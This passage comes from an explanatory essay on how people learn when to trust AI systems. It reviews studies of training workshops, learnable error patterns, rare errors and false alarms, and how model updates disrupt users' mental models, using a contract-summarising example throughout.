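| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
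| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop students were also better at judging whether the LLM's answers were correct. The biggest change was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled. The difference in complete prompts was not significant, so there is no clear sign that students had simply become suspicious of everything. Still, their final scores rose by only about one point, and both groups did poorly considering they had an LLM to help them.

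Students' answers to questionnaires about AI barely changed and did not predict which students would check the LLM's answers or score well. A school that evaluated the workshop by questionnaire would probably have concluded that it had little effect.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the comparison was not fully random. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less interested, their absence would have made the workshop look better. A test after two days also does not show whether the habits last.

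Telling people to be sceptical is much easier than running a workshop, but it may not work. The German research centre TRR 318 describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. The workshop also encouraged doubt, but it gave students a way to act on it.

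Letting people experience failures during training may also build the habit. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures in training later checked more of the information behind its advice. Their checking was still incomplete, and the researchers concluded that such training might not be enough to prevent this problem altogether.

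This result suggests a cheap exercise for the procurement manager's company. New staff could use the AI system to summarise five old contracts, one of which has a scanned schedule that changes the notice period, and then find out what they missed. They would learn that the system can miss scanned text, and that they had accepted a wrong summary without noticing.

### Correcting people's view of their own ability

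An exercise like that teaches people about themselves as well as the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested a tutorial of this type in the 2023 study where they found that people who overrated themselves relied too little on the AI. Participants solved logic problems with advice from an AI. The tutorial showed them that the advice could be wrong and helped them judge their own performance more accurately.

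People who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial, presumably because it corrected their underreliance. But the tutorial could make people who had underrated themselves rely on the AI less appropriately. One plausible reason is that they learned they were better than they thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and began to reject advice they should have taken.

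An employer who gave everyone this tutorial could therefore see little change on average while some staff improved and others got worse. If staff first took a short test and guessed their own scores, the employer would see who overrates themselves. The procurement manager's firm could use old contracts for this test too.

### Which training changed what people did

These studies taught different things and measured different outcomes, so only a rough comparison is possible.

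| What people learned about | How they learned it | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs in general (Puppart and Aru) | Text | Reliance | More underreliance, no clear fall in overreliance |
| LLMs in general (Chen and colleagues) | Video | Reliance | No overall change |
| An image classifier's errors (Linja) | Rules and practice | Prediction | Better |
| An LLM's errors (Stringham and colleagues) | Descriptions and practice | Prediction | Better on average, worse on some subjects |
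| Checking an LLM's answers (Clerc and colleagues) | Workshop with practice | Checking | More follow-up questions, fewer incomplete prompts accepted |
| An automated aid's failures (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey) | Practice | Checking | More thorough |
| Their own ability (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) | Tutorial | Reliance | Better or worse, depending on the person |

The evidence that training changes what people do is strongest for practice in checking AI output and weakest for teaching general facts about LLMs. Lessons about specific failures fall in between. They can improve predictions, but Mozannar and colleagues found that this kind of lesson did not raise the accuracy of human-LLM teams.

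The subject of the lesson may not explain this pattern, because the general lessons were also the ones in which people only read or watched. The French workshop also explained how LLMs work, and students might have ignored the explanation if they had not used it straight away. Linja's fourth study tested reading and practice separately for the same set of rules. Students scored 85% with the card alone and 88% with practice alone, not a significant difference. So reading may be enough when the text gives a specific rule and the test comes immediately afterwards, but changing a habit probably takes more than reading.

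None of these studies compared the same training with and without a self-explanation prompt. Stringham's participants wrote down their reasons for each judgement both before and after the lesson, so the effect of writing can't be separated out. Linja's students received the explanation in the feedback and did not have to produce it.

The contract exercise would be a good way to test the difference. After each wrong summary, half the staff could write down why they thought the chatbot had failed before reading the trainer's explanation, while the other half would read it right away. A month later, both groups would review new summaries. Some of those contracts should be entirely typed, with correct summaries, because staff who had learned only to distrust the chatbot would still do well on the scanned ones.

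## How rare, irregular and changing errors limit what users can learn

Staff could learn about scanned pages from the contract exercise because the chatbot misses them every time, and anyone who opens a file can see which pages are scans. Other errors are rare or follow no visible pattern, and an update can make even a correct lesson out of date.

Even a perfect mental model prevents fewer mistakes when an AI system's errors are rare. Compared with someone who accepts every answer, a user who knows exactly which ones are wrong avoids 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers if the system gets 20% wrong, but only 30 if it gets 3% wrong. No prompt or training course can prevent more than that, although 30 mistakes matter a great deal if each is an invented case in a court filing.

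### Which error patterns people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to do the task themselves.

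If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average, while a player who knows the error boundary earns 3.2 cents per object.

Players gradually learned simple boundaries. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour did not matter. Players earned less when Marvin erred on two combinations of features (such as red squares and small circles) than when he erred on one. They also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

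Random errors were harder for players to learn. When Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fitted the pattern, players improved over time, even if it got some of those objects right. But when it misjudged 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may partly explain this. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when the pattern had no exceptions, so players had less reason to learn the pattern. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, so ordinary users might learn even the simple patterns more slowly.

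The chatbot's trouble with scanned pages follows a simple pattern, so once the procurement manager knows it, she can convert the pages before asking for a summary. Players could use a similar workaround in a strategy game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Researchers had made the AI fail in specific situations, for example when the player had an odd number of marines and an enemy was in the bottom left of the map. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner. But the manager has no such workaround for the typed renewal clause, which the chatbot left out for no apparent reason.

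### Guessing from one answer to another

Nobody can try an LLM on every kind of question, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents 18,972 examples of people doing this. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

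For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their guesses would often have been reasonable for a person but were wrong for the LLM. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered an economics question that involved a calculation but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

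Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations, as estimated by a model trained on the survey, with the results of eight LLMs. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best (a score of 0.569 out of 1) for a user who relies on an LLM whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. It matched them worst (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model) for a user who needs to be 99% sure because mistakes would be very harmful.

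The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. But the gap is small, and at the 99% threshold the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, not on how many wrong answers it gives. GPT-4 could score worse and still cause less harm because it makes fewer mistakes.

People also assume that problems that are hard for humans are hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, while the average person got 67%, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder.

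This belief can persist despite a lot of feedback. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. The problems were colour-coded by type, and participants saw whether each choice had succeeded. Even so, when the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, only 55% ended up choosing humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", which a company could do at almost no cost, 73% did (p = .046).

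More recent evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten AI attempts to draw diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use the AI. People offered less after seeing more errors, but it made no significant difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether LLMs can predict the results of scientific experiments, experts' ratings of difficulty were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence. Human judgements of difficulty are evidently useful for some tasks, but users need to find out which tasks those are.

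### Easy questions that the best models get wrong

The best models now make far fewer mistakes than those Vafa and colleagues studied, but the remaining mistakes can be hard to anticipate. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that these models would answer all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, 86% of the time on average.

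If each of those 16 attempts failed independently, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 61% of the groups. The actual figure is higher because mistakes tend to recur on the same question. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, and when one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed only one question. A user who remembers which question the model got wrong has therefore learned something, but a rule about similar questions may not help her much.

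A user's own sense of difficulty could also mislead her. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical, logical and language ones, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on visual questions. A user who checks only the answers to questions she would find hard would often miss the models' mistakes.

The one broad pattern users can learn is that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. But an image in the question is still a weak reason to reject a top model's answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest single-try score of the five, at 95.6%. Even if all its mistakes had been on questions with images, it would still have got about 92% of those right.

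Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. An AI system could make fewer errors on the procurement manager's contracts, or more if they are long and badly scanned.

### When most warnings are false alarms

Suppose training enables the manager to flag 60% of the chatbot's wrong summaries, but she also flags 10% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 summaries if these rates stay the same while the chatbot improves.

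| | Chatbot wrong 20% of the time | Chatbot wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 200 | 30 |
| Wrong summaries she flags | 120 | 18 |
| Correct summaries she flags | 80 | 97 |
| **Share of her flags that are right** | **60%** | **16%** |
| Wrong summaries she misses | 80 | 12 |

She is as good as before at telling wrong summaries from correct ones, but most of her flags are now false alarms because there are so many more correct summaries to flag by mistake. To keep 60% of her flags right, she would have to wrongly flag only about 1.2% of correct summaries, down from 10%.

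If she rejects every summary she flags, she avoids 18 wrong summaries but throws away 97 correct ones, so by simple count her mental model now does more harm than good. The model is still useful if she treats a flag as a reason to check, because she finds an error in about one of every six flagged summaries, compared with one in 33 if she checks at random.

The same arithmetic applies to software that warns users about likely errors. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict from an LLM's internal activity, before the LLM answers, whether it will get a maths or coding problem right. This signal differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty, so it might catch mistakes that users would not expect. But if errors were rare and the classifier was no more accurate than the manager, most of its warnings would still be false alarms.

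Rare errors also give people less to learn from. If 3% of contract summaries are wrong, a user who tests five contracts would usually see no errors, and would need about 330 contracts to collect ten errors to compare. A trainer would have to gather the failures in advance, and the methods for finding patterns in failures already don't work well.

### What an update does to a mental model

An update that improves an AI's accuracy can make its users less accurate. Bansal's group tested this with the Marvin game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, the update introduced new errors. These workers did worse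 than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

The game's payoffs show how large the loss could be in an extreme case. Suppose Marvin was wrong about every blue square before the update, and blue squares made up 20% of the objects. The update fixes these errors but creates new ones elsewhere.

| Player's strategy | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Before the update, rejects blue squares | $3.20 |
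| After the update, still rejects blue squares | $0.20 |
| After the update, accepts everything | $1.00 |
| After the update, knows the new boundary | $3.40 |

Until she relearns the boundary, an experienced player would earn less than a beginner who trusts Marvin completely.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When they retrained classifiers on more data, performance improved in every comparison, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. These were small classifiers, so the percentages are weak evidence about LLMs, but the same measure would help anyone decide whether to retrain staff after an LLM update.

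LLM users may not notice an update, because developers can replace the model while the interface stays the same, as Hoefer points out in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*. During the work on *Humanity's First Exam*, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash began going to its successor. Successive versions can also differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of the question groups on the strict measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 74%.

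Changing a setting can have a similar effect. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual questions barely changed. A user who had learned at the high setting that the model was reliable at mathematics would be badly wrong at the low setting.

Outdated beliefs can also lead to underreliance. Hoefer studied 18 people using a calendar that turned spoken descriptions of their day into entries. It could handle long, rambling accounts, but some participants spoke in short, stiff phrases because of their experience with Siri or Zoom's transcription. The computer science students were the most cautious. Some participants relaxed as they used it more, and a few deliberately tested its limits, but most did not. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users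 new descriptions of an AI's behaviour with each update, so they don't have to discover the changes themselves.

### What stays useful after an update

Users can also learn things that depend less on the particular model. The most useful may be what an error would cost. Suppose it takes the manager five minutes to check a summary, and a check always reveals any error. With a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time, and with the same skill at flagging as before, her best policy depends on how much work an undetected error would cause:

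- **Less than about half an hour:** she should check nothing.
- **Between half an hour and six hours:** she should check only the summaries she flags.
- **More than six hours:** she should check everything, because even among the summaries she does not flag, about one in 74 is wrong.

Her knowledge of the chatbot's weaknesses affects her decision only in the middle range. The lawyer with the fake citations was well above that range. He needed to know that ChatGPT could invent a case, but not which cases it was likely to invent. Looking up every citation would also work with any later model, because an invented case is missing from legal databases whichever model wrote it.

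Users can also learn which answers they can't easily check. The manager can confirm a notice period by reading the relevant clauses, but to confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important, she has to read the whole contract. A better chatbot would make omissions rarer but no easier to spot. For an important contract, she may have to read it herself and use the summary only as a second opinion.

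This advice is hard to follow because people have to keep checking when they rarely find errors. Someone who checks every answer from a system that is wrong 3% of the time will find, on average, one error in every 33 answers, and may reasonably feel that the effort is wasted. Months of correct answers might weaken even the habit of asking follow-up questions that students picked up in the French workshop. A law firm would be safer requiring a citation check for court filings than relying on each lawyer to remember why it matters.
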